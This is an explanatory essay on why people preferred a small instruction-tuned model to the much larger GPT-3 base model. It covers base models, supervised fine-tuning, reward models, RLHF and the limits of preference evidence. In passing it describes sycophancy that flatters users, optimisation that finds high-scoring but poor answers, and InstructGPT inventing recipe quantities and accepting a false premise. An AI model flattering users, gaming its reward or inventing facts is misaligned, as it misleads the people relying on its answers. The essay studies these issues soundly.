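# Why people prefer instruction-tuned language models to larger base models, and what preference evidence measures

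## Base models, instruction tuning and preference judgments

In January 2022, the AI company OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that people preferred the answers of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the smaller model was made by further training a small version of GPT-3 on human-written answers and on human choices between answers. The large GPT-3 did not have this further training.

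Bigger language models usually do better, but people preferred a smaller instruction-tuned model to a larger base model. This result is less surprising given what the larger model had learned to do and who was judging it.

### What a base model does

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training also uses next-token prediction. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

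A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. More parameters leave room for more facts and subtler patterns, but require more computing. How a model responds to a prompt depends on the values of its parameters, which further training can change without adding any more. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which the difference between a tuned model's parameters and those of its base model is added to the base model in steps, gradually turning it into the tuned one.

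A base model has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Given a question, it writes text that could plausibly follow. The prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" might be followed by "How do I get grass stains out of jeans? How do I stop white towels going grey?" or by "Blot it with a dry cloth, rinse it in cold water, then soak it in detergent before washing." Both are plausible because a laundry-advice site could contain either a list of questions or the advice itself. Only the second helps someone with a stained shirt, but the training doesn't favour a continuation for being helpful.

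Base models can keep writing after they have answered a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on federal funding, a deadline in a gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the fact, so the problem with the base model's output was the text that followed.

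People who worked with base models therefore learned to write the prompt as the opening of the document they wanted. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of an essay, where the prompt should begin as if the essay were already under way, because a request for an essay is a different kind of text. Ouyang and colleagues list a sample GPT-3 prompt that gets a simple summary in this way. Its narrator is a parent whose second-grader has asked what a passage means. The prompt then gives the passage and ends where the parent's plain explanation would begin.

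A more systematic method is the few-shot prompt, which gives worked examples of the desired behaviour before presenting the new case. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses three question-and-answer pairs for its base models because they do not reliably follow a bare instruction. In another of its tests, the model had to describe a probability distribution. With one worked example, the base model's descriptions came within 0.20 of the target on all five tasks and within 0.10 on three, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. The tuned model came within 0.10 on all five. So on these tasks, at least, much of a base model's apparent inability is a matter of format, though not quite all of it.

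This makes base models awkward to judge in conversation. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives this as one reason for releasing two tuned versions of Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, alongside the base model.

The category of base models has also become less clear-cut since 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as its main example of a base model because newer ones such as Llama or Mistral may have been trained on text written by other language models. If so, they would probably give assistant-style answers more readily than GPT-3 did.

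### How tuning changes it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train the model to predict the next token, but on different text. Developers collect prompts and pair each with an answer that someone wrote or chose as a good example. Usually only predictions of the answer count towards the training loss, so the model is not trained to write users' questions. Fixed markers show where the request ends and the reply begins, and after enough examples the model learns to produce a reply after the marker.

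Instruction tuning changes a base model's behavior quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters trains on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples. At first it rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

SFT requires someone to produce many good answers, but comparing answers is easier than writing them. A reward model turns such comparisons into a training signal. It is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Its developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, until the chosen answer tends to get the higher number. The number predicts how much human judges would favour an answer. No step in this process checks whether the answers are true, so if confident mistakes fool the judges, the reward model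 will give such mistakes high scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats many times. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, because unrestrained optimisation tends to find answers that score well without being good. Unlike SFT, RLHF gives feedback on the answer as a whole, and on bad answers as well as good ones.

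InstructGPT, the family of models in the 2022 result, was trained with SFT and then RLHF. The term "instruction-tuned model" also covers models trained with SFT alone, so it helps to check which training a given study means. Assistants in 2026 have usually had additional stages of training. Lambert describes one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer, replaces the human choice.

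### What a preference judgment is

In a preference judgment, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. Some studies also allow ties, ask how strong the preference is, or have people rank several answers, though a ranking can be broken down into pairs. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer beats another model's. If judges choose model A's answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, its win rate is 60%. A rate of 50% means that the judges as a group favour neither model. When a study compares many models, a statistical method such as the Bradley-Terry model can turn the judgments into one score per model. A win rate can change with the opponent, the set of prompts or the group of judges.

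Scores on a benchmark with known answers don't depend on anyone's taste. The benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, such as "Who was president of the United States in 1955?", and the score is the share the model gets right. By contrast, Lambert asked two assistants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both poems, and no answer key could settle which is better.

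Much of what people want from language models has no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and roughly 18% were for classification or question answering. A study limited to questions with an answer key would have missed most of what those customers were doing, which is the main argument for asking people to choose between responses.

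The drawback of preference judgments is that a win is only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct. When both answers are wrong, the judge picks the less bad one. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark got 40% of the questions wrong, but a model could win 60% of its comparisons whether all the answers on both sides were wrong or all were right.

### Whose vote, and for what

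The people in the 2022 result were labelers, who are paid to compare or rate answers, usually to prompts that someone else wrote. A user is the person who wrote the prompt and wants the answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and for the main test it showed them prompts from customers of its API, the service through which developers send text to its models. OpenAI's announcement said explicitly that labelers preferred the smaller model, but readers can easily mistake labelers for users.

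The labelers had to infer what the customer wanted from the prompt alone, and could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading might differ from what the user meant, and that labelers could not see where an answer would end up. They also note that many of the customers were building products for other people, whose aims can differ from the customer's. For example, a customer may want visitors to stay on a site for as long as possible, which is not quite what the visitors want.

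Users are not necessarily better judges than labelers. A user knows what the question meant, but often asks it because they do not know the answer, which makes a false answer hard for them to spot. A labeler can work to written criteria and take time to check facts. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also be the one who votes. Letting that person vote gives an unfair advantage to answers that show sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

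Some preference judgments come from users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked them to choose, and the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets visitors compare models without knowing which is which. These people have a different stake in the answers than contractors do, so findings about contractors may not apply to them.

Whoever the judges are, they can prefer an answer for different reasons. In the wine stain example, a judge might see two answers. One says in two plain sentences to blot the shirt, rinse it in cold water and soak it in detergent. The other opens with sympathy, gives six numbered steps under headings, and at step four recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. The judge might respond to helpfulness, meaning whether the answer does what the user asked and gets its facts right, since a method that doesn't work is no help.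 The judge might instead respond to style, meaning length, layout and tone, or to safety, meaning whether following the advice could harm someone.

One judge picks the short answer because it is short, and a second picks it because of the bleach in step four of the long answer. A third picks the long answer because it looks thorough, and doesn't notice the bleach. The two-to-one tally for the short answer records none of these reasons.

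Written instructions only partly settle what labelers' preferences measure. Ouyang and colleagues gave their labelers definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but their definition of "helpful" included writing clearly and not rambling, which is partly a matter of style. The priorities also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. A labeler who saw the same two answers at both stages could have followed the instructions and chosen a different one each time.

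## The 2022 finding and later comparisons of size with tuning

The two models in the 2022 result differ in both size and training, so comparing them can't show how much either difference matters. Ouyang and colleagues also tested many other models, and those comparisons help separate the effects of size and training.

### The models

The researchers used GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B). At each size, labelers judged the base model, the same model with a few-shot prompt, a version with SFT only, and versions also trained with reinforcement learning, including InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning had made the models worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, so for InstructGPT the researchers mixed in some next-token training on the kind of text GPT-3 had learned from.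 This reversed most of these losses and barely changed what labelers preferred.

All of these models share GPT-3's architecture, so when labelers prefer 175B InstructGPT to 175B GPT-3, the tuning must be the reason. Labelers also prefer 1.3B InstructGPT to 175B GPT-3, which means tuning outweighed a 135-fold difference in size.

The small model's training relied partly on a larger model. The researchers used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT models of every size, and it had more than four times as many parameters as the smallest of them. A 175B reward model would have needed far more compute to run, and the researchers found that training one could be unstable.

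The few-shot prompt was a fixed prefix added to every customer's request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and proposed two candidates, and the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score was chosen. A customer could have written examples for their own task, so this baseline probably understates how well GPT-3 could perform with skilled prompting.

### The prompts

Customers had typed the prompts for the main test into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. They were using an early version of InstructGPT trained only with SFT, which OpenAI released in beta in early 2021. Ouyang and colleagues left out requests from customers' finished products because consent was easier to get in the Playground, where a notice told people that OpenAI might use their prompts to train later models. For most of the project, people got access through a waitlist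 that had begun with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards people with ties to the company.

GPT-3's users rarely wrote plain instructions, so OpenAI couldn't start from their prompts. Labelers instead wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training. Customers supplied most of the 33,200 prompts for the reward model and all of the 31,100 for reinforcement learning.

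The test set held 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Half of the prompts were at most 49 tokens long, or a few dozen words. The researchers' illustrative examples include requests for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career and for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Most requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the votes mostly concern tasks where an answer can easily ignore the request but has fewer chances to get a fact wrong.

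### The labelers and what they recorded

OpenAI screened candidates for the group of roughly 40 contractors by checking how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a loose cutoff of 75%. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The final choice was partly subjective. This procedure favoured people who already shared the researchers' idea of a good answer, a bias that matters when the same people judge the finished models.

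Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. In a group this small, 22% is about four people, and the half of the team that didn't reply may differ from those who did.

For each prompt, a labeler evaluated several models' answers one at a time, rating each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and then answering yes/no questions about it. These included whether the answer attempted the right task, obeyed explicit limits such as a maximum length, invented facts, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The labeler then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. For borderline cases, labelers were told to think about which answer they would rather get from an assistant who was trying to help them.

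The rankings record which answer labelers preferred, and the yes/no labels give some possible reasons. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one labeler each.

### Results at the same size

In direct comparisons, labelers preferred 175B InstructGPT's answers to 175B GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 percentage points). They preferred them to those of GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4 points), so prompting closed some of the gap, but less than half. Both figures are for the 175B InstructGPT, though readers could easily mistake them for the 1.3B model's win rates.

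Labelers liked the plain base models least, followed by base models with a few-shot prompt, then SFT models. They liked the models trained with reinforcement learning most.

In their yes/no labels, the labelers also judged that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task than GPT-3, followed explicit limits, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. Other labeled traits, such as violent content, appeared too rarely to compare the models.

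The labels on invented facts cover only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers to these tasks, and InstructGPT in 21%.

This comparison uses less data than the overall win rates because only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain. The researchers had too little data to separate the three model sizes reliably, so they pooled them. The 21% figure therefore describes the InstructGPT family and may not hold for the 1.3B model. The labels also don't cover facts that a model recalls from its training, such as a date in a history question.

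One of the published samples shows that a model can follow an instruction and still invent details. A labeler had written a prompt that gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 continued the recipe, adding an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT began with a similar line about baking, then listed ingredients, including eight zucchini, a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. The recipe gave no amounts for any of these. A shopper would still much prefer InstructGPT's answer because it follows the instruction, but a preference vote for it would not show that the quantities were invented.

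### Whether any instruction tuning would have worked

GPT-3 might have lost simply because it hadn't been trained on instructions, in which case almost any such training would have closed the gap. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 separately on two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn existing datasets for tasks such as translation, classification and question answering into instructions with answers. Each model trained on about a million examples. For each one, the researchers picked the saved version whose answers their own reward model scored highest, which gave both models a fair chance of being preferred by the labelers.

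Labelers preferred 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points. On the 1-to-7 ratings, FLAN and T0, which were tuned on public datasets, scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt.

InstructGPT had an extra advantage in these comparisons because it was trained with reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models were not. The SFT model is a closer match because it had no reinforcement learning either. It was trained on human-written answers to about 13,000 realistic prompts, while the FLAN and T0 models were trained on a million examples built from academic datasets. Yet the FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%.

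Ouyang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing. The datasets also lack the variety of requests that real users make.

Both reasons are plausible, but they also show how much the outcome depends on the test. Part of the SFT data came from the same source as the test prompts, and labelers wrote some of the rest to match uses that customers had described. FLAN and T0 might have done much better on a test of classification and short factual questions. The comparison shows that tuning has to resemble the requests people will make, but not that one collection is better for every purpose.

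### The small model against the large one

Ouyang and colleagues state in their abstract that labelers preferred answers from 1.3B InstructGPT to those from 175B GPT-3, but they give no direct win rate for this pair. Their chart plots how often each model beat a common opponent, the 175B SFT model, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. The 1.3B InstructGPT beat that opponent more often than 175B GPT-3 did. They add that the result holds when GPT-3 is given a few-shot prompt.

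A model that does better against a common opponent usually wins a direct comparison too, but not always. Suppose labelers rank three models' answers to each of ten prompts. On six prompts, they rank the SFT model's answer first, GPT-3's second and InstructGPT's last. On the other four, they rank InstructGPT's first, the SFT model's second and GPT-3's last. InstructGPT looks much stronger than GPT-3 when each is compared with the SFT model, because InstructGPT wins on four prompts and GPT-3 wins on none. But labelers preferred GPT-3's answer to InstructGPT's on six of the ten.

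The study shows no sign of anything like this. It would require GPT-3 to do better than the small InstructGPT mainly on prompts where the SFT model beats both. Labelers also rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, and these ratings largely followed the same pattern as the win rates.

The FLAN and T0 results allow a rough check on the method, because InstructGPT was compared with these models both directly and through the SFT model. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, or odds of about 2.76 to 1. FLAN beat it 29.8% of the time, or odds of about 0.42 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds that InstructGPT beats FLAN, about 6.5 to 1, or a win rate of 87%. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat FLAN 78% of the time. For T0, the same calculation gives 88%, and the direct win rate was 79%.

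In both cases, comparing the models through a common opponent gave the right winner but overstated the margin by about nine points. Ties, or differences in which prompts labelers judged, may explain some of the overstatement. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that labelers tended to favour the small model, but not any particular percentage. If the small model's lead was narrow, an error of nine points could matter.

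Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. In the checklist for the conference version of the study, Ouyang and colleagues said they had not included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. That version also omits the figures from the direct comparisons with FLAN and T0, but keeps the conclusion that labelers significantly preferred InstructGPT.

### Prompts and judges that might favour InstructGPT

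Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have been unfair to GPT-3. The prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, who had reason to write plain instructions, and GPT-3 handles these badly. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. A base model continues the text it is given, and their examples of these prompts include unfinished text, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after "3." and an outline for an essay on John von Neumann that breaks off partway through.

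The results didn't change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This test is a good answer to the objection because its prompts came from people who were trying to get useful work out of GPT-3. The researchers left out few-shot GPT-3 because the prompts were already written to suit that model.

Another problem is that the labelers in the main test came from the team whose answers and rankings had trained InstructGPT. If these 40 people liked a certain tone, the reward model would have learned to reward it, and the same people would then have voted for it in the test. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group, the held-out labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team.

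The researchers also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned also applied to labelers outside the training data.

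This result rules out the possibility that InstructGPT won by matching the quirks of a few dozen contractors, but its advantage may still depend on tastes that both groups shared. The held-out labelers came from the same two hiring services and were also doing paid work for OpenAI, whose researchers wrote the labeling instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that through those instructions they tuned the models partly to their own preferences. Neither group wrote the prompts, so the experiment also can't show whether the customers who did would have preferred the same outputs.

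### What the tuning cost

Training 175B GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Training the 175B SFT model took a further 4.9, and training 175B InstructGPT took 60, which is under 2% of the compute used for GPT-3. These figures leave out the labelers' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues report that even with data collection and experimental runs included, the total was a fraction of what GPT-3 cost.

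"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concludes that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that tuning existing models was a better use of money at the time than training larger ones. The paper limits the second claim to the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

Sixty petaflop/s-days of tuning would do little for a model that had not first gone through 3,640 petaflop/s-days of pretraining. The figures are a good reason for a company to tune a model it already has, but they aren't evidence that pretraining matters less.

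### Earlier and later tests on summaries

OpenAI had already seen a small model beat a larger one on a narrower task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using posts that came with short summaries by their writers. Some models learned only to imitate those summaries. Others were then trained further with RLHF, based on labelers' choices between summaries.

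Labelers preferred the 1.3B feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. As in the InstructGPT study, both models were compared with a common baseline, so these figures don't show how often labelers would prefer one model to the other.

The larger model here, unlike a base model, had been through supervised fine-tuning on the task being tested, so it had already learned to write summaries of roughly the right length. The plain pretrained models needed examples in their prompts to write summaries at all. The result is therefore evidence that learning from comparisons can beat learning from examples, even in a model a tenth of the size. Extra size still helped, since a 6.7B feedback-trained model significantly outperformed the 1.3B one.

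Part of the advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the 6.7B model's win rate over the posters' summaries fell by about five points, to about 65%. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback training and imitation. If it explained a similar share of the 18-point gap between the 1.3B model and the larger model, about 12 points would remain.

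Labelers also rated the 6.7B models' summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained model scored highest on all four, with its biggest lead in coverage. 45% of its summaries received the top overall mark, compared with 20% of the imitation-only model's and 23% of the posters' own. Labelers were therefore probably not rewarding length alone, though longer summaries have an advantage on coverage.

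Different researchers later tested InstructGPT on summaries as well. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators compared several models' summaries with human-written ones. GPT-3's summaries won 19% of the time and InstructGPT's won 35%, give or take 4 to 5 points. InstructGPT did better, as expected, but evaluators still preferred the human summary about two-thirds of the time. A direct comparison between the two models would have favored the tuned one without showing that both usually lost to a person.

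The researchers' own method did better than either. They fine-tuned a model on summaries revised using people's written comments. With only 100 of these comments, the model's summaries reached 51%, about level with the human summaries. Tuning for one task can evidently improve a model more on that task than InstructGPT's general tuning does. These results show the effect of tuning but don't test whether it can make up for a model's smaller size.

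### A 2026 test with a language model as judge

*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (Jansen, 2026) reports a larger set of comparisons between sizes. Jansen fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of five sizes, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to make decisions by a fixed procedure. The model lists the options and criteria, weights each criterion, scores every option on every criterion, recommends the option with the highest weighted total, and then explains the recommendation.

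The test used 100 example questions, chosen from several fields to suit this procedure. The judge was an LLM, Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.1, so the results contain no human preferences. Each cell in the table shows how many times out of 100 the judge preferred the fine-tuned model in the row to the original model in the column.

| Fine-tuned model | Original 27B | Original 9B | Original 4B | Original 2B | Original 0.8B |
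|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 61 | – | – | – | – |
| 9B | 53 | 79 | – | – | – |
| 4B | 49 | 81 | 82 | – | – |
| 2B | 35 | 62 | 66 | 87 | – |
| 0.8B | 12 | 31 | 26 | 71 | 98 |

Fine-tuning helped at every size, especially for the smallest models. It could also make up for a moderate difference in size, as when the fine-tuned 2B model beat the original 9B model 62 times. No smaller model clearly beat the original 27B model. The fine-tuned 4B and 9B models came out about even with it, and chance could easily explain any differences. The fine-tuned 0.8B model lost to it 88 times.

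In 2022, the 1.3B InstructGPT did better than a model 135 times its size, but here a model 34 times larger than its rival won easily, probably because it was already a capable assistant. Jansen calls the original models "base" models, but uses the term for models without the new fine-tuning and never says whether they had only been through pretraining. The original 27B model also produced the training data, which required it to carry out the decision procedure step by step from prompts and then write up its conclusions. It is hard to get a model that has never learned to follow instructions to do this.

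If the original models were already instruction-tuned, the table shows how far extra training for a specific task can make up for smaller size among assistants. The InstructGPT study addressed a different question. The small models also learned from examples that the 27B model generated, so some of their gains may reflect the larger model's abilities.

The smallest model's results are a reason for caution about the judge as well. The fine-tuned 0.8B model did all the required arithmetic correctly on only 2 of the 100 questions, and 96% of its scores for individual options were wrong. The judge still preferred it to the original 0.8B model 98 times, and correct calculations are very unlikely to have been the reason.

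### How rare the original comparison has become

Comparing models of the same size isolates the effect of tuning, as in the 85% result for 175B InstructGPT and Jansen's same-size comparisons. Jansen and Stiennon and colleagues also compared smaller models with larger ones, but the larger model in Stiennon's summarisation study had been tuned, and those in Jansen's study probably had been too. The InstructGPT study is the only one of these in which people compared a small tuned model with a much larger one that had only been pretrained.

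Researchers now have little practical reason to repeat the 2022 comparison of tuned and base models, because developers routinely tune the models they offer as assistants. Someone choosing a model in 2026 is normally comparing tuned models of different sizes. The 2022 figures come from GPT-3, on short and mostly English prompts, and newer base models may already behave more like assistants. The advantage of tuning over size could therefore be smaller today, but finding out would take a new test with human judges and models known to have had only pretraining.

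## Why a larger base model gives less useful answers

A base model may be able to do a task and still do something else when asked. Ouyang and colleagues compare outputs from the 175B versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on a French prompt that asks for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog, while GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts in French, including one about a child whose imaginary friend helps him travel through time.

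Another prompt shows a short program for calculating binomial coefficients and asks what the list C is for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, without choosing one. InstructGPT answered that the list stores values of the coefficient while the program runs. The researchers note that this isn't quite correct, but it does address the question.

GPT-3's outputs make sense as predictions of how a document continues. On the web, an instruction to write a story about a frog probably belongs to a list of writing exercises, so another exercise is likely to come next. A question about a piece of code may well come from a test, in which case answer options follow. A larger model predicts such documents better, so if a prompt most likely comes from a worksheet, the model writes a more convincing worksheet instead of a more useful answer.

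The researchers chose these prompts to show the difference but didn't select the outputs. They report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. Every attempt uses the same parameters and differs only in the random choice of tokens, so GPT-3 must have been able to answer but lacked a strong enough tendency to do so.

Later base models fail in similar ways. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four patterns: repeating the question, adding new questions, giving background instead of an answer, and answering in a form that people dislike.

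### What each stage of training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of InstructGPT's training, teaches the model to answer a request instead of continuing it with another request. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the same labeler-written answers 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting the wording of answers it hadn't trained on, but further passes still raised its reward-model scores and labelers' ratings. So even in SFT, how well a model predicts a labeler's exact wording is an imperfect measure of how useful its answers are.

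In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking except ties. Nine answers make 36 pairs. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise this loss:

$$L(\theta) = \underset{\text{prompts } x}{\text{mean}}\;\Big[\,\underset{\text{pairs } (w,\,l)}{\text{mean}}\; -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,w) - r_\theta(x,l)\big)\Big]$$

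$x$ is a prompt, $w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $l$ is the other answer in the pair. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each answer a score $r_\theta$. The formula averages first over the pairs in each ranking and then over prompts, so that prompts with long rankings don't count more. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the reward model scores the frog story at 1.5 and the list of further prompts at −0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a labeler would choose the story is $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. If the labeler chose the story, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.13. If the labeler chose the list, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the parameters much more. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. The researchers shifted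 them so that answers written by labelers averaged zero.

This stage leaves the language model's outputs as they were, but it determines what the third stage will push them towards. There, the language model writes answers to customers' prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts its parameters to maximise an objective. InstructGPT used a version called PPO-ptx, which mixes in pretraining text:

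$$J(\phi) = \underset{x,\,y}{\text{mean}}\,\big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y)\big] + \gamma\; \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\,\big[\log \pi_\phi(t)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad d(x,y) = \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The SFT model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, stays fixed. The first average is over customers' prompts and the answers the model in training writes to them, and the second is over passages $t$ from GPT-3's pretraining data.

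Training on the reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the model still sometimes writes a list of prompts instead of a story, a low score makes such lists less likely.

The next term is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The drift, $d(x,y)$, is large when training has made an answer much more likely, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.02, scales the penalty. If each token of a 50-token answer has become 2.7 times as likely, the penalty is one point of reward. A one-point difference in reward between two answers means that the predicted odds of a labeler preferring the higher-scoring one are 2.7 to 1. The model can therefore move fairly far from the SFT model's wording, but only for answers with clearly higher scores.

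The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well and doesn't depend on labelers' preferences. Its weight, $\gamma$, is 27.8 for InstructGPT.

The reward model learns from labelers' choices, so training on its reward also passes the labelers' habits on to the language model. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result, went through factors such as the cannonball's density, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that this hedging arose because they had instructed labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

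When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. They think it accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one.

### How much better prompting could have done

In the 2022 study, adding a few-shot prefix to GPT-3's prompts cut the odds that 175B InstructGPT's answer was preferred to GPT-3's from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The prefix left GPT-3's parameters unchanged, so the drop roughly indicates how much of GPT-3's disadvantage came from not using abilities it already had. The remaining gap may reflect things GPT-3 couldn't do, the limits of one generic prefix, or both.

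In 2023, two research groups tested how little it takes to get good answers from a base model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others. They varied the requests but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant.

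Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with other models' answers to 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. This is a strong result for 1,000 examples, though all these models are now out of date.

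The test may have favoured LIMA a little. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge significant contact between the writers of these prompts and the writers of the training prompts. Most of the other models also had different pretraining, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning. The closest match is Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples, and crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers in that comparison too. A small, carefully prepared set of examples can evidently beat a much larger one, though a larger set prepared with the same care might have done better.

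In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues tuned one 7B model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the first model's answers about half a point higher on a six-point scale. The filters removed answers with few votes, but they also selected for style by removing answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

Lin and colleagues compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the query and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. On average, 77.7% of these tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens outside the top three were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However"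 and "sorry". The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

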